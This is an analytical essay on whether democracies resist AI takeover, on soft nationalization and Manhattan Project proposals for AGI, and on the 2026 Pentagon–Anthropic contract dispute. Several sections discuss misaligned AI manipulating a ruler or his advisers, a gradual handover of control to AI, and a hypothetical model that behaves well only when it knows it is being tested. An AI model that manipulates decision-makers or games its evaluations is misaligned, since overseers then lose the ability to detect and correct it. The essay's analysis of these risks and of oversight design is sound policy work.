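# National security pressure and the centralization of frontier AI in democracies

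## The claim that open societies are better protected from an AI takeover

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do most of the work of building it. As their systems have become useful to armies, spies and hackers, rivalry with China has led some people to propose that democratic governments direct, merge or buy these companies, on the model of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Such a project might keep a democracy ahead of its rivals. But the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks democracies have some protection against AI because power in them is spread among many people, and the project might weaken that protection.

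Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Facebook's recommendation algorithms in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017 are a crude early example. Facebook had set them the goal of getting people to spend more time on the site, and through trial and error they came to promote hate and outrage, which did this best. In an interview, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that the algorithms' recommendations contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya minority, an outcome nobody at Facebook had asked for. He cites internal Facebook research which estimated that 53 percent of all the videos people watched in Myanmar had started playing automatically.

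In an AI takeover, misaligned AI gains lasting control over a society against the will of its people. An AI system that knocks out a power grid has caused a disaster, but it hasn't taken over if people can switch it off and repair the grid.

A coup by humans who use AI is a different thing again. Suppose a general shuts down parliament with surveillance software and autonomous drones, and all of it does exactly what he tells it to do. His country has lost its freedom to a man. Harari draws the same line in the quotation that heads The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026): "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human". The line matters for policy because the remedies can pull apart. Perfectly obedient AI would end the danger of misalignment, and it would also make the general's job easier, since he would need fewer soldiers and clerks who might refuse. (The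 two can run together as well. A ruler might seize power with the help of an AI that later steers him, and then the thing to ask is whose aims win in the end.)

Finally, exposure is how likely a society is to suffer an AI takeover, given how it builds, checks and uses AI. It covers only this risk, not the overall quality of a government, so a free country that runs everything on AI may be more exposed than a brutal regime that hardly uses it.

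### One ruler or many obstacles

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, Harari treats states as ways of moving information around. He explained the idea to Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, before that year's American election. In a dictatorship, all the information flows to one hub, which sends back orders. In a democracy, plenty of information reaches the capital, but companies, associations and private citizens also deal with one another directly and make most decisions without asking permission. Democracies also keep what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and a free press, which can find and reverse the centre's mistakes. Here, a pluralistic society means one where several independent centres of power can refuse, expose or reverse a decision.

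Harari points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, whereas generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In his view, where one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, which a skilful courtier can exploit. A dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate more capable than any courtier. Harari told Gardels that learning to manipulate a Putin or a Maduro would be, for an AI, "like stealing candy from a baby".

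An AI could take power from a ruler by controlling what he knows. If it sifts every report and drafts every option, he still signs the orders but no longer decides much. SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* quotes Harari's view that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

He contrasts the United States with a dictatorship. An AI that learned to manipulate the president, he told SpotMedia, might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, major corporations and non-governmental organizations. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

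Harari's claim compares how vulnerable democracies and dictatorships are to an AI takeover; he doesn't say that AI is bad for dictators overall. Soviet planners could not process all the information that reached Moscow, but AI might do it for their successors. It can also watch a whole population without an army of informers. He told SpotMedia that he fears such surveillance empires, and that a single computer deciding to kill everyone and take over the world is "extremely unlikely". A dictatorship could therefore gain power from AI while becoming more vulnerable to it. *Will AI shape our political future*, Deccan Herald's review of *Nexus*, describes this as an alignment problem for autocrats, because a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible is also strong enough to act against the ruler who ordered it.

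As evidence, this is little more than an analogy. The people who brought down emperors often had soldiers or a claim to the throne, and an AI adviser starts with neither. Autocrats may also be careful. Harari told SpotMedia that no dictator wants to build something stronger than himself that he can't control, which seems like a motive for unusual caution. According to SuperSummary, he responds that institutions strong enough to regulate AI would also limit the dictator. That seems right, but it makes the argument strongest for regimes that refuse to build such institutions and much weaker for those that build some. Harari offers the scenario as a warning, not a prediction.

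### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that an AI would gain power by manipulating people, as Harari imagines. *AI futures* (2026), a commentary on his views, says he expects great harm to come more from the manipulation of humans than from a superintelligence seizing the world's nuclear weapons. In a July 2026 interview, *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), he was still warning that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath". Congress and the courts are obstacles to an AI that needs consent or obedience from the people in them, but they would be much less of an obstacle to one that broke into computer systems directly.

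The obstacles also have to be independent of each other. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 50 percent chance of winning over any person or body it works on. A dictatorship with one decisive ruler then falls half the time. Harari's American list has six entries besides the president, and if the AI must win over all six and each attempt is independent, its chance is 1 in 64, or under 2 percent. But if senators' aides, judges' clerks, newsrooms and company boards all take advice from the same AI model, whatever fools one of them will probably fool the rest, and the chance rises back towards 50 percent.

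The calculation also assumes that an AI must win over all six institutions. If winning over any three were enough to paralyse the others, its chance of success would be 42 in 64, or about 66 percent, even with full independence, and the democracy would do worse than the dictatorship. Real institutions don't work like coin tosses, but the calculation illustrates that having many institutions gives no protection unless an AI has to get past most of them, one at a time. It also gives a reason to count developers separately from checks, since each additional developer is another place where misaligned AI could arise, as well as another source of people able to spot it.

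The obstacles to a takeover also work only if people notice that something is happening, and Harari's later interviews fit poorly with his argument on this point. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian report of an interview he gave to The Economist, reports him saying that AIs will take control within ten years, though he adds that this is not inevitable. In that account, banks hand over financial decisions until people no longer follow how the system works, and in war AI increasingly selects the targets while humans still pull the trigger. The account doesn't involve a captured ruler. He made a similar argument to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in a conversation published in November 2026. According to *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură persoană*, he fears that AI could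 build systems of finance, government and science beyond humanity's collective understanding within five to twenty years.

If institutions hand control to AI gradually, Congress has no attack to oppose. Each bank or ministry has its own sensible reason to hand over more decisions, and competition may even push a free economy to do so faster than a planned one. Deccan Herald raises a related worry that voters can hardly hold their leaders to account for decisions that an AI made in ways they don't understand. If a gradual takeover is more likely than a sudden one, democracies have a smaller advantage than *Nexus* suggests, and it depends more on inspectors and technical knowledge than on the separation of powers.

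Last, the argument rests on the assumption that the democracy stays a distributed network. Harari acknowledged this to Gardels, saying the constant danger is that the centre uses its power to accumulate more. He named Russia and Venezuela as countries where voters gave power to someone who then would not give it back. If the government controls the courts and the media, elections alone don't correct anything. So the protection depends on power being distributed in practice, and a country can lose it without changing its constitution.

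Harari also begins his account when the AI is already whispering to the president, and considers who else it would have to deal with. If a secret government project built the AI, the first people it could deceive would be the project's staff and whoever commands them, and Congress, the governors and the press might not know that it exists. How well the obstacles on Harari's list would hold then depends on the kind of project, and governments have many kinds to choose from.

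### How far a government can go

In *Soft Nationalization*, a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argue that the realistic choices lie between private companies and a Manhattan Project, the two options that much of the debate has assumed. Nationalization ordinarily means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" for control that the state gains by other means, adding one policy lever after another as its security worries grow. They expect the United States to do this, but say explicitly that they don't recommend it.

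They list thirteen sets of levers and sort them into management, operations, security and finance. Ranking some of these by how much say the government gets produces a rough six-step scale.

Procurement is the lowest level of government involvement. The government contracts to buy a particular AI technology, much as it already does with the data-analysis company Palantir. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract. Few people would call this nationalization, and TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026) says the same of government grants.

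Security rules are the next source of pressure, and they bind even companies that never wanted the government as a customer. The export controls on advanced chips that the Biden administration introduced against China in 2022 are one example; compulsory security clearances for researchers would be another. Such rules can fail to achieve their purpose. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls at all. Companies' own decisions can also strengthen the case for state control. Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and offered it only to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the company had thereby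 "already conceded the central premise behind state control". That slightly overstates the case, because a company that limits its own release keeps the right to change its mind, though a government might want to hold that right instead.

Under a compelled contract, the company can no longer decline the government's order. The standard American example is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its order ahead of a contractor's other work. TBPN Digest calls this control without equity. The company keeps its shareholders and management and can go to court, but it works for the state while the order is in force.

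A minority stake lets the government influence an AI company as a shareholder. Cheng and Katzke have in mind a stake of roughly 10 to 25 percent, which the state might buy on the market or receive in return for capital. Even a smaller stake can carry weight if it comes with special rights. Some governments that privatized state companies kept a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, which can give them more influence than a quarter of the votes would.

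In a directed single project, the government makes the leading laboratories, or their best teams, work together under one federal agency. In the best-known forecast of this kind, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a Manhattan Project for AI. Investors might keep owning the companies for years, but the companies would stop competing from the first day. This is the step at which the number of frontier developers in the country can fall to one.

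The top step is full government ownership, for which Cheng and Katzke cite the railway company Conrail in 1976 as a precedent. They also describe a hypothetical case in 2035, in which a biotechnology start-up's AI proves capable of designing viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys all the shares, takes over the staff and bans similar private research. Even this purchase would not change the number of general-purpose frontier developers.

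Cheng and Katzke think the government is unlikely to nationalize the big AI companies outright. They counted more than $1 trillion of private funding in the industry and tens of thousands of people working in it. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business. A buyout would meet fierce resistance in the courts and in Congress, and the government could probably get what it wanted through lesser measures. The Atlantic reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after about a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars. The aggregator Claw Times summarized the article as saying that a full seizure is "in all likelihood not going to happen".

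That offers little comfort, because a government can gain power over AI companies without owning or merging them. In another of Cheng and Katzke's hypothetical scenarios, American intelligence learns in 2029 that China has swarms of drones that fight without human control. The US government responds by requiring AI companies to devote substantial resources to military work. It also puts its own people on their boards, demands security clearances for key researchers and requires permits to use the best chips. It doesn't buy any of the companies, and several go on competing, so the number of owners and developers would change little. Yet these companies would find it hard to refuse the government, and the ability to refuse is the reason "major corporations" are on Harari's list.

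### Four questions for every case

Harari gives a reason to care about the spread of power, and Cheng and Katzke list ways to reduce that spread. Neither offers a way to judge how exposed a particular arrangement leaves a country, so this reference uses four questions of its own to assess every case.

1. How many independent frontier developers remain? Companies that must build what a single office tells them to build count as one for this purpose, whatever their logos say.
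2. Who can refuse an order? A right to refuse counts for little if a company would lose its chips or its licence by using it.
3. Who outside can inspect? The inspectors need access to the systems themselves, and neither their pay nor their information should depend on the people they inspect.
4. How can the arrangement be undone? It might lapse on a fixed date, or a court or legislature might end it. It also matters what would be left to go back to once the staff have moved and the state holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

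These answers can vary independently. In Norvia, an invented country, eight private frontier developers compete fiercely. A security law lets one minister give any of them binding orders in secret, forbids them to show test results to outsiders, bars the courts from hearing complaints and has no end date. In Selmar, also invented, the state owns the only frontier developer. A judge must approve any order to deploy a new system, inspectors who answer to parliament can test every model, staff may take concerns to those inspectors, and the project ends after three years unless parliament votes to renew it.

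Suppose an engineer in each country finds that a new model behaves well when it knows it is being tested and badly when it doesn't. In Norvia, the engineer's company can tell only the minister, who wants the model by the end of the month. The other seven companies may have the same problem and no way to learn of it. In Selmar, the finding reaches an inspector who can bring it to the judge before anyone deploys the model. But Selmar has no second developer whose staff could check the inspectors' work with equal skill. If the inspectors rely on the project's own AI to do the testing, Selmar's inspections may be less effective than they appear.

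## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

The fullest case for a single directed project in the United States comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. By his account, retold in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI considered this a leak. He then founded an investment fund focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series. As an investor in AI, he has a reason to want others to believe that AGI is near, though he may still be right.

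The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the US government will end up in charge of frontier AI. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a description of what will happen, whether people like it or not, but he also argues for it, calling the project the only sane option and urging an early start. His reasons for the prediction and for the policy are mostly the same.

### From capability to merger

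Aschenbrenner's argument starts with a forecast that the computing power and algorithms behind leading models would keep improving about as fast as they had been, which made AGI plausible by 2027. He expected AI agents to automate software engineering and then AI research. With perhaps a hundred million copies working, they might make a decade of progress in a year, and by 2030 they would produce superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that the early date rests on assumptions that need closer scrutiny.

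Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the technology would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He imagines superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could fire them. He argues that no government would leave such a technology to a start-up.

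Aschenbrenner also thinks the companies can't protect the technology. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlights his prediction that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Later, China could copy the weights of a finished system. Keeping its spies out would take extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms, less freedom to leave the job and physical protection for data centres. He thinks this need for security is in some sense enough by itself to require a government project.

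Aschenbrenner also argues that a chief executive who commanded a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, without needing his employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. Democracies already put elected governments in charge of the biggest weapons, and the courts, laws and habits that restrain those governments have lasted for centuries. He also thinks government control would make development safer. If a new system shows worrying signs, its developers might want to delay the next training run by three months, but a company that delays alone falls behind its competitors. He argues that regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week, though he admits that he isn't confident a government would handle this well either.

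He used Covid as his model for how Washington would come to support the project. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in power took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted trillions of dollars. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after the first frightening demonstrations of AI and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies. The leading laboratories would then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), possibly through a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would be running by 2027 or 2028.

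The weakest step in his argument is the one from state involvement to a merger. Guards, vetting and counter-espionage could protect three companies as well as one, though at greater cost, and Congress could put several companies under the same emergency rules. Only two of his reasons require a merger. It would bring all the chips together and stop American companies racing one another. He also expected the cost of computing to leave only two or three leading developers, so a merger probably seemed a smaller change to him than it would to someone counting every frontier company.

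### The forecast at the end of 2026

By December 2026 the companies had not merged. Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that he predicted the project for 2027 or 2028, but the dates he gave for other parts of the forecast had already passed.

He predicted the change of mood well. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). She finds the nuclear comparison throughout official rhetoric, policy debates and the press. Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic kept from general release, also provided something like the frightening demonstration he had predicted.

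The government's response to the alarm looks different from his account. Washington had launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, signed a voluntary accord with the companies and set up a Super Intelligence Force, but it had not merged the developers. When Gibbons wrote in September 2026, the heads of private companies were still deciding which models to release. Covid may therefore have been a misleading guide. The pandemic response showed that an alarmed government can act quickly, but a government alarmed about AI can still prefer coordination to a takeover of the industry.

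The prediction of leaks is harder to check, since a successful theft of secrets may never become public. A November 2026 joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". Extraction usually means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. It doesn't require a spy in the laboratory or a copy of the weights, so moving researchers to a secure site would do little to stop it while the company keeps selling access to the model.

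The same report discusses at length the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a problem that Aschenbrenner's chapter mostly leaves aside. These models had spread through the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. The report's first recommendation is to build an American alternative. A secret project to build superintelligence wouldn't give a small American firm a cheaper model to use, and none of the report's five headings for recommendations mentions AGI or a merger.

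### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved. The Commission advises Congress but can't make policy. Congress was opening trade with China when it created the Commission in 2000, and wanted someone to watch the results, as commissioner Mike Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*.

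The definition that follows describes AGI first as AI that is as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, and then as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different targets, because a system could match an ordinary professional in every domain and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematician. Congress would need to know which one it was funding, because a programme with an unclear goal has no obvious stopping point.

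The Commission asked for two powers. One was broad authority, with funding, for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves funding one year at a time. A longer commitment makes it easier for a company to justify building a data centre, but it also makes the programme harder to undo, since a later Congress may have to pay to cancel the contracts.

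The other power was a "DX" priority rating for goods in what the Commission called the AI ecosystem. DX is the higher of the two ratings for orders under the Defense Production Act, so it would take the programme to the level of compelled contracts. If two developers are waiting for the same chips and power equipment and only one belongs to the programme, the DX rating sends the goods to that developer first. In a long enough shortage, the other may fall behind the frontier even though no one has closed or bought it.

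The recommendation therefore differs somewhat from Aschenbrenner's project. It refers to "companies" in the plural and doesn't ask them to merge, so several developers could remain separate. It gives the executive branch control over funding and over who gets supplies first, but it doesn't provide for outside inspectors, a right to refuse or an end date. Congress could add all of these when it wrote the law, although the word "racing" suggests that the Commission's priority was speed.

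The evidence for a race to AGI was thin. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report judged the United States and China "neck and neck", with the lead changing from one technology to another. That judgment covers critical technologies in general. China could be level with the United States in several of them without having a crash programme for AGI, and the text of the recommendation doesn't cite one. This matters because an American programme that openly aims to win a race could give Beijing a reason to enter one.

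The report's introduction also fits poorly with its first recommendation. It warns that Xi Jinping has gathered so much personal authority that probably nobody could now dissuade him from risking a catastrophic conflict. This is similar to Harari's worry about power in one person's hands. Yet the recommendation doesn't name anyone who could dissuade the head of an American AGI programme, beyond whatever control Congress kept through the budget.

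A year later, the proposal was no longer among the Commission's public priorities. The *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations and singled out ten. Nine of the ten are public, and an AGI programme is not among them. The other, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so it could include one. The public priorities on AI shifted to enforcement, through tracking technology for advanced chips and a rule that foreign customers could only rent the most powerful exportable chips over the cloud.

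The Commission later proposed another big national goal, this time for quantum computing. It wanted Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030 and fund it significantly, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). For this recommendation, the commissioners openly assumed that China was racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and was probably hiding its best work. That may be prudent, but someone who assumes this can take an absence of evidence as a sign of good concealment, which makes it hard to imagine a discovery that would persuade them to call off the race.

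The Commission also recommended a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would run. So it was willing to have the state own a factory, but one for military equipment, where the armed forces are the natural buyer.

By November 2026, the AI supply chain had its own chapter in the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which examines China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights", from the silicon in the chips to the finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations in the report, ten of them priorities, and named AI, chips and data security as the focus.

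### Theft and sabotage

Security remains the best reason for the state to get involved, since no company has an intelligence service or an army. Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises the government on AI risks, emphasised security in its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project*, which cites the theft of AI systems and the sabotage of data centres as reasons for the state to step in.

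Theft is an argument for a merger. A thief needs to succeed only once, so if four companies hold systems of similar power, he can target the company with the weakest security. A single well-guarded site would deny him that choice. Sabotage is an argument against a merger, unless the government can guard one site much better than several. To halt American progress, a saboteur would have to damage the data centres of all four companies, but only one cluster if they merged.

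Security measures would also make it harder for staff to warn outsiders about a misaligned system. In the project Aschenbrenner proposes, researchers would work under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. An engineer at an ordinary company who thinks a model is deceiving its testers can quit and tell a journalist or join a competitor, at some legal risk. At the secure site, the same engineer might face prison for talking. Some secrecy is necessary, because nobody should publish the weights of a dangerous system. But a report of a failed safety test usually reveals much less than the weights do, and a project that classifies both loses outside help it could safely have received.

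### How well the nuclear comparison fits

The original Manhattan Project was smaller than its reputation suggests. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that the project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion in today's economy. The Apollo programme peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Aschenbrenner notes that even the B-29 bomber cost more than the atomic bomb.

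The original Manhattan Project began slowly. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't start until December 1941. No industry was selling nuclear power to the public then. The government had to create most of the workforce and the factories, so it decided how to organize them. An AI project would have to take people and machines away from companies that already have customers and shareholders, which would give those companies a reason and the means to resist.

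The original Manhattan Project was so secret that, as Aschenbrenner points out in a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the bomb. He thinks a new project probably shouldn't repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. That would be a modest improvement on the 1940s, because confirmation lets senators question a director once, before the work begins, but doesn't give them access to later test results.

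The Manhattan Project had one customer, the military, and one intended use. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describe AGI as closer to a general-purpose technology, valuable in countless fields. They base much of their case against the comparison on this difference, arguing that a country that invented AGI first and locked it away could lose to one that applied it better. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of huge construction projects, since China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and has been expanding its power generation by five times as much each year as the United States.

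Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo as a model because it was public and civilian. Their version would fund safety research, technical approaches that companies neglect, more energy, and help for small businesses that want to use AI. They argue that secret military development would destroy public trust, as happened to nuclear power, which is still associated with the bomb despite causing only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. That example is weak evidence on its own, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened people too. Apollo was also a race against a rival superpower. An open programme gives China more to copy, but Chessen and Martell accept this because they think attempts to keep the knowledge secret will probably fail anyway.

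Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful on one point, the danger of giving one person a huge responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polling that Gibbons cites, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. She thinks power is similarly concentrated among the heads of AI companies. Aschenbrenner shares her worry about chief executives, but his proposed remedy is modeled on the control of nuclear weapons, where the chain of command ends in one person. Copying that arrangement would give a manipulative AI the single target that Harari warns about. An AI project could instead require a second person's approval, because a decision to train or deploy an AI system nearly always leaves time for it, whereas a president may have only minutes to answer a missile attack.

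Governments also have alternatives to the state project that Aschenbrenner calls "inevitable". They can regulate the companies, help them with security or negotiate limits with rivals. He concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so his claim of inevitability depends on his timetable being right. Such a forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If officials in Washington and Beijing both believe that state projects are certain, each side has a reason to begin first, and sceptics on each side have less reason to object.

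### Whether the state still has money to add

Berg and Ho tried to estimate how big a training run a national project could support, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that computers perform. They assumed that the US government would start the project, that it would pool the computing resources of private companies, and that it would spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak. They didn't recommend or predict such a project.

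At Apollo's share of GDP, the project would have $244 billion a year for three years. Berg and Ho assume that 80 percent would go to hardware and that computing power per dollar would rise 30 percent a year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A separate estimate, based on the trend in the chipmaker Nvidia's sales, gives the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

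The project's demand for electricity looked manageable. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. Berg and Ho are less sure about chip supply and timing. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it would also threaten the supply of chips. Very large training runs also need smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available.

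Since then, private spending has exceeded the budget in their thought experiment. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported the four companies' combined investment plans for the year. As a share of the economy, that $725 billion is about three times Apollo's peak and six times the Manhattan Project's. Aschenbrenner had expected Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power, but the companies were providing most of the money themselves.

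The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the $725 billion covers buildings, networks and ordinary cloud services, some of them abroad. Four competing companies spend it, so nobody could spend all of it on one training run. Even so, an Apollo-sized budget would add only about a third to what these four already planned, and a Manhattan Project-sized one would add about a sixth.

Public money could still matter where private investors see no return, as with several items on Chessen and Martell's list, such as safety research and approaches to AI that are not commercially fashionable now. It could also matter if investors lost confidence and the companies cut their plans, and the state might then gain influence as the lender of last resort. But while private money is plentiful, a company can do without a government contract, and an administration that wants more control has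 to rely on its legal powers.

Those powers would make the most difference if the government used them to pool AI chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year, even if the government couldn't speed up the supply of energy. But if one project takes most of the chips, other developers can no longer train frontier models, and their researchers can't test the project's claims on their own systems. A government that wanted only better security could leave the chips where they are and give several companies guards, vetting and warnings from its intelligence services, though it would give up the extra year.

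## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Trump administration used its legal powers against Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use Anthropic's model Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused to permit two uses. Within days the president told every federal agency to drop the company, and the defense secretary told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

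### The contract

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users got special models called Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than the one for the public. They could use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

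In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. (An official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read a whole city's overnight.) Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which would be a small case of misalignment. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

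In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

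### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War, and three of its seven titles are still in force. Title I lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and fill them before others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III funds loans, grants and purchases that expand production. Title VII lets the government demand information from industry and lets competitors cooperate under official supervision. Willfully disobeying an order under Title I risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

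The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders for weapons and parts, but presidents have also used the Act for other purposes. In 2020 Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators. That is about as close as the Act has come to forcing a company into a new line of work, though GM was already preparing to make them. In 2022 Joe Biden used the Act to get ingredients to makers of baby formula. In 2023 he used its information power to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests, but not to hand over the models. Trump revoked that order in 2025.

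Hegseth threatened to obtain Claude without its usage limits, which is probably the demand that the Act supports best. Anthropic already supplied the model, and removing the limits wouldn't have required retraining Claude Gov because they existed only in written policy. The company could answer that the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and that it had never sold Claude to the military without these two limits. The government might reply that a usage policy isn't a term of sale, or it might rewrite its own rules.

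An order to train a new Claude without safeguards would be harder to defend. The Act covers anyone the president finds capable of filling an order, and Anthropic can train models. But the same rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply to anyone. Anthropic could also argue that deciding what a model will and won't write is a form of speech, which the government may not dictate. And the priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the president couldn't use it to stop Anthropic's engineers from resigning.

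The Act looks weakest as a way to take the model weights. A government lawyer could cite the power to allocate materials, a term the Act defines broadly enough to include some technical information. But the original Act had a separate title that let the president requisition property in return for compensation, and Congress let that title lapse in 1953. A judge would probably ask why Congress had needed it if the power to allocate already let the president take property.

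Lawyers have little guidance besides the text and a few old cases. No court had to decide these questions because Hegseth carried out his other threat instead.

### The limit that the Supreme Court set in 1952

If the Act doesn't grant enough authority, a president might claim that his office alone gives him the power to seize a company's assets. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman feared that the army would run short of steel, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies kept ownership, and their presidents were to go on running the mills under government direction.

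The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and he found no such authority here. Truman's role as commander in chief didn't entitle him to take over private industry at home. Congress had given presidents some powers to take property, including those in the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions.

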